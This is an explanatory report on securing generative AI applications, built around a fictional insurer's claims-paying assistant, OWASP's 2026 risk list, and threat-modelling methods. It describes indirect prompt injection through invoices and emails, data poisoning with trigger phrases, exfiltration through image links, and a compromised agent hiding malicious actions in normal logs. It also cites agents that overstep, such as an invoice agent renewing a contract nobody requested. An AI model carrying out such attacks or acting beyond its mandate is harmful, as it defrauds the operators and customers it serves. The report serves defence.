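# Securing generative AI applications from design to retirement: risks, design patterns and control frameworks

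## What a generative AI application is and why it is hard to secure

A generative AI application is software that sends input to a generative model and uses the output. The term covers the model, the data stores it draws on, the tools it can operate and the ordinary code that connects them. In most of these applications, the model is a large language model (LLM), which is trained to continue text and follows instructions written in ordinary language. Examples include customer-service chatbots, assistants that search a company's files and programs that pay invoices on someone's behalf.

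Much of the work of securing generative AI applications is familiar. They run on servers, hold passwords and have bugs, so the usual protections apply. The new difficulty is that the model reads its instructions in the same stream of text as the material it works on, so anyone who can add text to that stream may be able to redirect the model. Input that makes the model depart from what its developer intended is called prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it tops the list of LLM risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, for the third year running.

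Governments took up the subject in 2023. That June, Lindy Cameron, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in a speech against adding security to AI systems years after building them. The NCSC referred to the speech when it announced its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November. Agencies from 17 other countries co-published the guidelines, which covered all kinds of machine learning and every stage of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. A 2024 textbook chapter focused on applications built on generative models and covered their risks, common designs and controls together.

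ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, organises the work into five successive phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The 2023 guidelines had no phase for end of life. This last phase is easy to forget, but an unused application can leave behind working passwords and copies of customer data.

### The claims assistant

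A fictional insurer uses an LLM to help with small claims. (All figures about it are illustrative.) Its claims assistant reads the emails and attachments that claimants send, looks up policies and customer records, drafts replies, and can start payments of up to 500 euros.

| Data, tool or user | What it is | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Emails, photos and repair invoices, 40,000 messages a month | Write anything into it |
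| Policy documents | Terms and rules on what the insurer covers | Read the published ones |
| Customer records | Names, addresses, bank details, past claims | Supply some of the text, such as the description of an old claim |
| Search and look-up tools | Functions that fetch policy passages and customer records | Reach them only by way of the model |
| Drafting tool | A function that saves a reply for an employee to check and send | Receive the reply |
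| Payment tool | A function that starts a payment of up to 500 euros | Receive the money |
| Claims handlers | The employees who use the assistant | Write to them |

Claimants have no account on the assistant and never see it. Their words still make up most of what it reads.

### One request from email to reply

A claimant writes to an insurer that a stone has cracked her windscreen and attaches a repair invoice for 320 euros. Several parties are involved in handling the claim, and ETSI names their roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data, and end-users use it. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Here, the insurer is the application's developer, operator and data custodian. The company that trained the model is also a developer.

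The application's code first assembles the context, which is everything the model reads when it produces an answer. The system prompt goes at the top and contains the developers' standing instructions on what the assistant is for, what tone to take and when to pass a claim to a human. The insurer's developers control that text. Below it, the code places the user input, which here is the email and the text of the invoice. The insurer owns the mailbox but doesn't control what the messages in it say.

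The code then retrieves policy passages about windscreens and adds them to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It usually turns the email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then searches a vector store, a database of such lists, for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the email's. This step is owned by the data custodian, in practice the department that decides who may edit the policy documents.

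The code then sends the whole context to the model, which in this case runs on the provider's servers. The provider owns the model and decides how to train it and when to replace it. The insurer sees only the text that goes in and comes out.

The model first outputs a request for a tool, which is a function it can call. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. It outputs a structured request, such as the name of the look-up function and a policy number. Code then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the customer's record, then requests a payment of 320 euros. Ownership depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's customers run client tools in their own applications, while Anthropic runs server tools such as web search. The payment tool belongs to the insurer, so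 the insurer's code receives the model's request and can block it before anything reaches the bank.

The last step is the output, a draft reply. A claims handler (the end-user) reads and sends it, and the insurer (the operator) is responsible for what it contains.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions apart from data

Before drafting its reply to the windscreen claim, the model receives the insurer's instructions, a stranger's email, policy terms and the results of two tool calls as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Markers label each stretch as system, user or tool text, but the markers are tokens too, and the model uses all the tokens in the same way, to compute what is likely to come next. A developer can add a sentence telling the model to treat the email purely as data, which may help, but that sentence is also part of the sequence.

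Engineers who know web security tend to recognise this as SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on the databases behind websites. If a site pastes a visitor's input into a query written in SQL, the language of database queries, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can get the database to execute it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they fix the command in advance and leave a gap for the value. The database engine cannot interpret anything in that gap as a command.

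Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that both attacks turn data into an instruction, so a developer who has learned to distrust input from a search box will know to distrust an email. But parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection by separating data from instructions, do not work for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post the NCSC published in December 2025, David C argued that an LLM contains neither to separate, "only ever 'next token'". He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable". A team can therefore only reduce the likelihood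 and damage of an attack, or use something other than an LLM if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Model developers have tried to restore the boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI assigns each instruction an authority level based on its source and tells its models to prioritise instructions accordingly. It reports that training on tasks where instructions conflict made its models more robust to injections hidden in tool output. *ASIDE* (2025) attempts to build the separation into the model's architecture. Its evaluation places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input, and a model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. A model can improve its score, but this falls short of the guarantee a parameterised database query provides, where the engine never executes the inserted values.

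Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, also found evidence that how a text sounds counts for more inside a model than its label does. They trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations which label a stretch of text carried. They used identical text under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label itself. Then they relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still classified the messages as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, while the probability for tool output never passed 20 per cent.

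In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command the same and varied the wording around it. The success rate was 2 per cent where the model's activations least resembled those for user text, and 70 per cent where they most resembled them. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the largest commercial models. The finding offers a reason why a model can do very well on a benchmark of known attacks and then fail against a new phrasing. It may have learned to recognise the known attacks without learning to identify the source of the text.

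In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, told a conference that there was still no reliable mechanism for enforcing privilege boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Direct and indirect injection

In a harmless example from David C, a recruiter's application tells an LLM to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line of text in their CV asking the system to approve them for interview. The candidate has no access to the application, but the line reaches the LLM when the recruiter uploads the file. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is hidden in content from a third party. If the employer also offered applicants a chat window and the candidate typed the same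 request there, the injection would be direct.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, do not separate direct from indirect prompt injection. That is reasonable from the model's side, since the words arrive in the same sequence either way. For whoever runs the application, the two differ mostly in permissions. A direct attacker is a user whose session the application can restrict, whereas an indirect attacker acts through someone else's session. The windscreen claimant has no right to look up customer records, but the assistant that reads her email does. Stricter logins for claims handlers would not prevent this kind of attack. The insurer has to treat every incoming message as untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that an attacker could have written or altered.

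### Kinds of application and what each exposes

A public chatbot with no tools and no access to company data has the smallest attack surface. Anyone can type anything into it, so direct prompt injection will happen, but the bot can only produce text. An attacker may extract the system prompt, get the bot to say something embarrassing or run up the bill.

Most companies build on a model provider's interface instead of running their own model, which makes them dependent on a supplier. Every request sends text outside the organisation, and the provider may change the model that the product uses. It also becomes less clear who is responsible for security. The NCSC and its partners observed that organisations using an outside component seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge its risks. They concluded that the component's provider should take responsibility for security further down the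 supply chain, or at least explain the risks it cannot remove. This only partly helps the insurer, because the provider can warn that injection remains possible but does not know that the insurer's application lets the model request payments.

A document assistant's context can include text from anything it can search, so anyone who can edit a file in the store, or publish a web page that the search might return, can put text into that context. The store also holds documents that only some employees are allowed to read, and the model will use whatever the search returns, even if the user isn't allowed to read it.

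A fine-tuned model is one that a company has trained further on its own examples. Someone who slips bad examples into that training data can shape the model's behaviour before anyone uses it, which is a form of data poisoning. An attacker can also infer sensitive facts about the training data from the model's answers, which ETSI calls model inversion. A company can delete a poisoned document from a store in a minute, but removing its influence from a trained model usually requires retraining.

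An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out a series of tool calls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists an agent's parts as the model, tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, and warns that each widens the attack surface. Memory, for instance, can carry an injected instruction from one task into the next. Tools increase the potential harm most, because an injection that would otherwise produce a bad answer can set off a chain of actions. Some older defences also work less well for agents. Fogel said that in some attacks, lists of approved commands made the attacker's job easier because the agent already had permission for everything the attack needed.

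Poireault also reports that Fogel used the developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The claims assistant always has the first two, and it has the third whenever a busy handler sends a draft without reading it closely. Fogel cautioned that attacks can succeed with only two of the three, so lacking one does not make an application safe. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and an assistant that reads bank details and starts payments is hard to reconcile with that advice.

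Systems with several agents are harder to secure because the agents may trust one another. The same agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose outputs other agents come to accept without checking. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action under its own identity. The insurer would have a similar weakness if it added a second agent to issue refunds and let it treat the claims assistant's summaries as verified fact. A line hidden in a repair invoice could then influence the refund agent, even though that agent never read the invoice.

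## The main risks and what incident records show

The *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, which OWASP (2026) published in August, covers prompt injection and many risks that don't involve hidden instructions, such as tampered model files and wrong answers. The list has no legal force. Auditors and corporate buyers still treat it as a baseline, according to Respan, a company that sells security tests for AI agents and has paraphrased all ten entries in a guide.

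### The ten entries

Prompt injection (LLM01 in OWASP's numbering) makes a model follow instructions in text that it should treat only as data. Agents that read outside content are the most exposed. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list adds instructions hidden in images, audio and video, so the insurer has to treat the photo of the cracked windscreen as untrusted, as well as the email. An injection saved to memory or a document store affects every later session that reads from there. *Why Read the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 Now?* (NTT Data Intellilink, 2026) quotes an OWASP example in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form. An employee's AI assistant reads the text and uses the employee's permissions to copy out a database that the attacker could not access directly.

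Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) occurs when confidential data leaves through an unapproved channel. That channel can be the answer on the screen, but Respan also lists logs, tool call arguments, embeddings and response timing. The insurer's assistant could handle a claimant's bank details correctly and still leave them in a debugging log that every developer can open. The data often comes from users. Infosecurity Magazine notes that people accidentally enter personal data, financial details and passwords, which the application later reveals to someone else. This can lead to a data breach and trouble with regulators. Document assistants, assistants with access to customer records and models fine-tuned on private data are the most exposed.

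Excessive agency (LLM03) means that an application lets the model do more than its job requires. OWASP attributes it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The claims assistant could have all three problems. Its look-up tool might still contain an editing function that nobody removed, or log in to the database with an account that can delete records, and the payment tool might send money without a handler's approval. The entry applies whether the model malfunctions because of an attack or because it misread an email. Agents are the most exposed to this risk, and chatbots without tools are hardly exposed to it.

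Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disputes the high ranking of excessive agency in an article by ReversingLabs, a software security company. He argues that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps. That may justify letting an agent restart a failed job, but it is hard to see how it would justify letting a claims assistant delete customer records.

Supply chain risk (LLM04) covers everything an organisation gets from others, including ordinary software, models, training data and adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without retraining all of it). An attacker can tamper with any of these, or upload a file that is not the model its name suggests. Repositories usually describe where a model came from, but the description does not prove that the file is genuine. A bad component can introduce a backdoor, bias the application's answers or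 make it fail. Companies that download open models and adapters are the most exposed. The insurer rents its model, so it mostly has to rely on the provider's assurances.

Data and model poisoning (LLM05) can happen wherever a system takes in data, including document stores as well as training examples. Poisoned training data is hard to notice because the model may work normally, and so pass routine tests, until a particular trigger phrase appears. OWASP has now added to this category attacks that use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour. Fine-tuned models and document assistants whose files many people can edit are the most exposed.

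Unbounded consumption (LLM06) is possible because running a model is expensive and sending it a message costs almost nothing. Attackers can slow an application down for everyone, run up its bill ("denial of wallet") or collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Agents multiply the effect. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, and that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget without any attacker. Suppose the insurer processes 40,000 ordinary messages a month at 5 cents each, for a total of 2,000 euros. If one sender's attachments took a hundred times as much computation, 400 of them would double the bill. A limit on the total number of messages would probably not stop them, because they would add only 1% to the volume. Public chatbots and agents are the most exposed.

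Misinformation (LLM07) occurs when a model produces something false but believable, and a person or another program acts on it. It doesn't require an attacker. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical security flaw, which wastes three hours of an engineer's time. The claims assistant might misread an exclusion in a policy and draft a refusal for a claim that the insurer should pay. Any application that gives advice is exposed. The risk is greater with agents, because there may be nobody to check a wrong answer before it leads to a wrong payment.

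OWASP broadened the 2025 edition's "system prompt leakage" into hidden context exposure (LLM08), which covers everything the application shows the model but not the user, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. According to SecureFlag, the severity ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden text contains and how far security relies on its secrecy. If the insurer's system prompt only sets the tone of replies, a leak hardly matters. If it includes an instruction to pay claims under 100 euros without checking the photo, a fraudster who sees it learns what to ask for. An SC Media article produced with OWASP relays the advice to assume that outsiders could discover hidden context and to keep passwords out of it.

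Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) affect the search step in RAG. Many of these attacks work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions, so a prompt injection filter would miss them. An attacker may be able to reconstruct a document from its embedding, or plant a passage that the search ranks above the genuine one. Where several customers share a vector store, one may learn about another's documents even though the login system works. Document assistants are the most exposed, but agents that keep their memory in a vector store have the same weakness.

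Improper output handling (LLM10) means that the application uses the model's output without checking it. A browser, database or command line that receives this output may execute it, which could let an attacker run a script in an employee's browser or take over a server. Output can also leak data without being executed. Some programs automatically load any image linked in a text, so a draft reply containing such a link could send a claimant's details to an outside server as soon as the handler opens it. Web applications and coding assistants are the most exposed. This entry fell from fifth place to tenth even though OWASP widened it to include, for example, insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the entries above it had become more urgent.

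A single attack can involve several entries in the OWASP Top 10, which makes incidents harder to count. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an overview in Chinese, describes a diagram in OWASP's guide that arranges the ten entries in rings. Attacks enter at the outer ring, and the resulting harm is at the centre. Excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling are in between, because they usually make an attack worse rather than start it. For example, a hidden line in a repair invoice that makes the claims assistant pay a stranger would be both prompt injection and excessive agency.

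### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions solely by a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, it also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to analyse the records. Of these, 6,639 (86 per cent) had enough detail to classify.

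The vote counts for three-quarters of OWASP's ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but they wanted a wide gap between the two to be able to move an entry. For example, voters put misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

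Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. For sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, the vote and the incident data broadly matched. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Wilson described the new method as testing the community's expertise against real incidents. The test is limited, because OWASP chose a weighting that allowed the data to adjust the experts' ranking but not overturn it.

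The new order also changes what some identifiers mean. For example, LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is now unbounded consumption, so an assessor who finds it in an old audit has to check which edition the auditor used.

### Why the records contain so few prompt injections

According to OWASP, few clean exploits reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent prompt injection. This is plausible up to a point, since a well-built application can block a payment even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions, and companies rarely publish attacks that failed.

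But heavy defence does not usually keep a risk out of the records. Developers have a reliable defence against SQL injection, yet new cases constantly appear in vulnerability databases. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks about as high in the incident data as in the vote. OWASP would have to explain why defence keeps one risk out of the incident data and not the other. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them, which would be surprising if defence were keeping the numbers down.

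Under-reporting would produce the same low count. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many organisations use. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (Ramdan, 2025) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025 and could let a single crafted email extract data without the user clicking on anything. EchoLeak has an entry in these databases because Copilot is widely used. If someone tricked the insurer's own assistant into paying a false claim, there would be no product to list, and the insurer would have good reason to keep quiet. It might not even know, because the payment would look like any other in the logs. Misinformation is easier to spot, because a customer may complain or a judge may look up a cited case and find that it does not exist. Part of the gap between the two risks may therefore be a difference in visibility.

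The classifiers may also have put injections under other headings. Incident reports tend to start with the harm, and the cause may be missing or come to light later. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant leak a contract, the incident fits sensitive information disclosure just as well as prompt injection. Excessive agency could cover even more cases, since that heading applies whatever made the model misbehave. People could check this by rereading a sample of the records and counting how many involved an injection under any heading.

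One explanation, and the one that would most weaken the case for OWASP's ranking, is that there have been few real attacks. Researchers like to demonstrate prompt injection, but criminals can still steal passwords and send fake invoices, which may be easier. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) offers evidence that this is changing. It reported in August that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to target AI agents. This shows that criminals are interested, but not that they had used the tools successfully or that attacks were already common. OWASP's list appeared the same month, so the incident data would mostly predate any attacks made with those tools.

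Under-reporting and misclassification seem the more likely explanations, because both follow from where OWASP got its records and how it sorted them. Checking whether defences kept the count low would require figures on blocked attacks, which a database of public incidents does not provide. Either way, the low count is weak evidence that the risk is small. The insurer would learn more from its own logs, for example by counting how many incoming messages contain instructions addressed to an AI and how many of those changed what the assistant did.

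The high count for misinformation also needs careful interpretation, because incident counts measure how often something goes wrong, not how much damage it does. A thousand invented citations might do less damage than one leaked customer database. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that practitioners think mainly about attackers, while the most expensive failures on record involve no attacker. The focus on attackers is a good explanation of why voters ranked misinformation so low, but incident counts can't support the claim about expense.

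### Other ways of sorting the same risks

In December 2025, OWASP announced a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor that has tools and memory and affects other systems. The agentic list's entries include hijacked agent goals, insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. Mend.io suggests asking whether each AI component can call tools, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and what it can write to. The claims assistant can start payments, so the insurer needs both lists.

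NIST AI 100-2 E2025, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is mainly useful for describing attacks precisely. It classifies them by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt the system, corrupt its output, extract private data or misuse the model for something its developer forbids. For example, a malicious invoice that makes an assistant reveal bank details is an attack on privacy during deployment. This vocabulary helps when two teams use "poisoning" to mean different things. The report does not rank the attacks, so a team with a small budget would still have to decide which to address first.

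MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' techniques, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE and modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for conventional cyberattacks. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each step, such as gaining access or stealing data, and illustrates them with case studies. NIST would classify the malicious invoice as a type of attack, while a security team using ATLAS would write out the sequence: the attacker sends the invoice, the model follows the hidden instruction, the look-up tool fetches the bank details and the reply discloses them. The team can then consider at which step it would detect the attack. ATLAS is less useful for misinformation, which may not involve an attacker.

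Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises top-ten lists for covering the life cycle thinly and for being hard to turn into controls. The first criticism still applies to the 2026 list, which has no entry on retiring an application. When Eric sorted the ten entries by where a defence would go, six concerned the handling of a single request and only two, supply chain and poisoning, concerned the life cycle. He put the other two, unbounded consumption and misinformation, under resources and trust.

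OWASP has partly answered the second complaint. Invicti reports that the 2026 guide has an appendix mapping the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. An assessor can use the mapping to find the matrix's controls for "excessive agency". Someone still has to turn those controls into a requirement specific enough to check, such as which account the payment tool uses and who approves a payment.

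The table rates how exposed four kinds of application are to each of the ten risks. The ratings are judgements based on how each risk works, not on incident counts. For these ratings, the chatbot has no tools or company data, the document assistant can only read, and the fine-tuned model has no search or tools.

| Risk | Public chatbot | Document assistant | Fine-tuned model | Agent | Example at the insurer |
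|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Medium | High | Medium | High | A hidden line in a repair invoice |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Low | High | High | High | Bank details in a debugging log |
| Excessive agency | Low | Low | Low | High | A look-up tool that can also delete records |
| Supply chain | Medium | Medium | High | High | A tampered software library for reading attachments |
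| Data and model poisoning | Low | High | High | Medium | A false rule in the policy documents |
| Unbounded consumption | High | Medium | Medium | High | Attachments that take a hundred times the usual computation |
| Misinformation | High | High | High | High | A wrongly drafted refusal |
| Hidden context exposure | Medium | Medium | Low | High | A leaked threshold for checking photos |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Low | High | Low | Medium | A planted passage that outranks the real policy terms |
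| Improper output handling | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | An image link in a draft that sends out customer data |

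## Deciding what to build and drawing up a threat model

A threat model is a written account of what an application has to protect, how it could come to harm, and what the team will do about each danger. Some security standards require one. It comes before the choice of controls, because a team that doesn't know how money or data could leave an application can't tell which controls would help. A team can draw one up in eight steps:

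1. State what the application is for.
2. Ask whether it needs a generative model.
3. Choose the kind of application and establish who controls each part.
4. List the assets, meaning everything whose loss or corruption would do harm.
5. Draw how data flows between the parts.
6. Mark each point where untrusted content enters.
7. List the actions that could have serious consequences.
8. Rank the risks and give each one an owner.

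### Purpose and kind of application

A useful statement of purpose makes clear what the application may not do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that detects an expiring document-signing subscription and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount might be acceptable, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. For the insurer, "settle small claims that an existing policy covers" rules out goodwill payments to angry customers, while "help with claims" is too broad to exclude anything.

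Conventional software would stop at the renewal, which matches none of its rules. That is a good reason to use a model only where the task needs one. The insurer needs a model to read free-form emails and draft replies. Ordinary code can check that a policy is in force and that the payee is the policyholder, in the same way whatever the email contains. For the simplest claims, a web form might replace the model.

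An assistant that only drafted replies would save the handlers less time, but no attacker could use it to start a payment. The insurer wants the system to start payments, so it is building an agent.

### Who controls each part

The application's owner can only secure what it controls. *Securing generative AI*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, provides a scoping matrix for working out what that is. In Scope 1, employees use a consumer chatbot on the same terms as anyone else. In Scope 2, the organisation has a contract with the provider. In both scopes, the organisation controls only its own data and relies on the provider for the rest. In Scope 3, it builds an application on someone else's model, so it controls the application and the customer data, while the provider controls the model and its training data. An organisation that fine-tunes the model (Scope 4) also controls the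 tuning data and the tuned model, and one that trains its own (Scope 5) controls nearly everything.

The claims assistant is in Scope 3. The provider has to protect the model from tampering, but the insurer decides which records the model receives and what the tools can do. AWS advises owners of Scope 3 applications to assume that prompt injection can succeed and to limit the consequences.

In late 2025, AWS added a matrix for agents, *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which distinguishes agency (what an agent may do) from autonomy (how far it acts without a human). AWS illustrates the matrix's four scopes with a calendar agent. In Scope 1, the agent finds a free slot and a person books the meeting. In Scope 2, the agent books it once the person approves, and in Scope 3 it books without asking for approval. In Scope 4, the agent books a slot without any request, after reading in a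 meeting summary that people agreed to meet again.

The claims assistant doesn't fit into one scope. Its replies belong in Scope 2 because a handler sends them, but its payments are closer to Scope 4 in the insurer's first design, because a stranger's email triggers them and nobody approves them. The insurer would do better to scope each action separately than to choose a middle scope for the whole assistant.

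Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, argues that AWS's name for Scope 1, "no agency", is misleading because a read-only agent still chooses what to search for and can collect data it shouldn't. He also argues that a single scale conflates whether an agent can write data with how independently it works. An agent that reads millions of transactions unsupervised poses a different risk from one that changes records with approval. He proposes a grid with separate axes for write access and independence.

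Both schemes help decide how much oversight an agent needs, but neither classifies agents by who wrote the text they read. An agent that handles only internal tickets and one that handles strangers' emails could fall into the same category. AWS sells products for many of the controls it recommends, which matters little for its account of who controls what but more for its advice on what to install.

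### Assets, entry points and actions

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness. The insurer should therefore list correct claims decisions as an asset, along with its money and customer records.

The next step is to draw a data flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Many teams then go through the diagram with STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. OpenAI thinks such methods still work for agents, as long as teams treat the agent as an actor in the organisation and not just as a service.

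Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) are less satisfied in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They tried three methods adapted to AI on a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. Its diagram had 27 data flows and ten processes, three of which used an LLM. The methods found different threats, and all gave limited support for supply chain risks and human-centred security issues. They tested only one system, but it resembles the claims assistant closely enough that the insurer should add by hand supply chain risks, such as a tampered library for reading PDFs, and human-centred issues, such as a handler who trusts every draft.

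Diagrams also mark trust boundaries, the lines where the level of trust changes. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) drew eight of them for a healthcare system and assumed that data flows inside each boundary were secure. That assumption is risky when text can act as an instruction. For example, an instruction in a claimant's description of an accident could sit in the insurer's customer record for a year before reaching the model from an internal database.

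*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) instead puts the model itself outside the trust boundary. It assumes an attacker who controls content but not code, and who wants the agent to call a tool with values the attacker has chosen, such as a different payout account. This describes the dishonest claimant well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends handling tool outputs defensively too, along with emails and uploaded files. The insurer's table of entry points then looks like this:

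| Entry point | Who can influence it | Assets at risk | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, photos and invoices | Anyone | Money, customer records | A payment to a stranger, or someone else's details in a reply |
| Look-up results, including old claims | Past claimants | Money, customer records | The same, long after the text arrived |
| Policy documents | Employees who can edit them, or someone using their accounts | Correct decisions | The same mistake on hundreds of claims |
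| Saved notes, if the insurer adds memory | Anyone whose text the model has read | Any later claim that uses the notes | An instruction that outlives the email it came in |
| Handlers' requests | Employees | Customers' privacy | A search for a neighbour's record |
| Model and library updates | Outside suppliers | All of the above | A change in behaviour that nobody tested |

The assistant can take three kinds of action: look up a record, save a draft and start a payment. David C advises judging the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. By that measure, the 500-euro limit offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies to each payment and nothing limits the number of payments. If each of a month's 40,000 messages led to a 500-euro payment, the insurer would lose 20 million euros. OpenAI suggests asking what is the most consequential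 outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision, and the first design never requires such a decision.

Microsoft also recommends deciding at this stage what the system should never do. Changing a customer's bank details would be an obvious candidate.

### Two quick tests of a design

A full threat model takes days, but two rules of thumb from 2025 can expose a dangerous design in minutes. One is to check for the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

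However, teams often overlook a way for data to leave the system. Willison reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images that loaded from outside servers, so opening one could leak data. The claims assistant has a similar problem with its drafts, and the payment tool may be another channel, since a bank transfer usually carries a reference that the recipient can read. The assistant therefore has all three parts of the trifecta even if handlers check every draft before sending it.

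The trifecta covers only data theft. Even if the insurer closed every channel through which customer data could leave, a hidden instruction could still make the assistant pay a stranger 500 euros, because the attacker doesn't need to receive any information.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) was partly inspired by the trifecta and covers more. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

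- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes payments and edits to records. An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check. The claims assistant has all three, so it also fails this test. It would fail even if the insurer closed the outbound channels, because it could still change state.

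Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog, welcomed the rule but objected that its diagram labelled any combination of two properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts as the second property, so an agent without it could only change things that don't matter much. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it means the test depends on what a team calls sensitive. An insurer that counted only personal data as sensitive might give an agent invoices and a payment tool but no customer records, and wrongly conclude that the agent had passed.

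The rule can also miss dangers that arise between agents. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built an accounts-payable team in which one agent read suppliers' emails, another approved payments and a third made them. No agent held much power, but text from an email could pass from one to the next. Checking the agents one at a time missed unsafe combinations that analysing the whole team revealed. Memory creates the same difficulty across sessions, because an agent that reads a saved note may take in untrusted content without opening an email.

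Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Human approval may be the weakest part of the rule. Willison reports a study, published by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic approval system, and claims handlers might be more careful with money than the testers were with commands. Still, if a quarter of the insurer's messages led to a payment, handlers would have 10,000 payments a month to review. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends that a human make the final decision on financial transactions, but also warns that people approve by reflex when they are asked too often.

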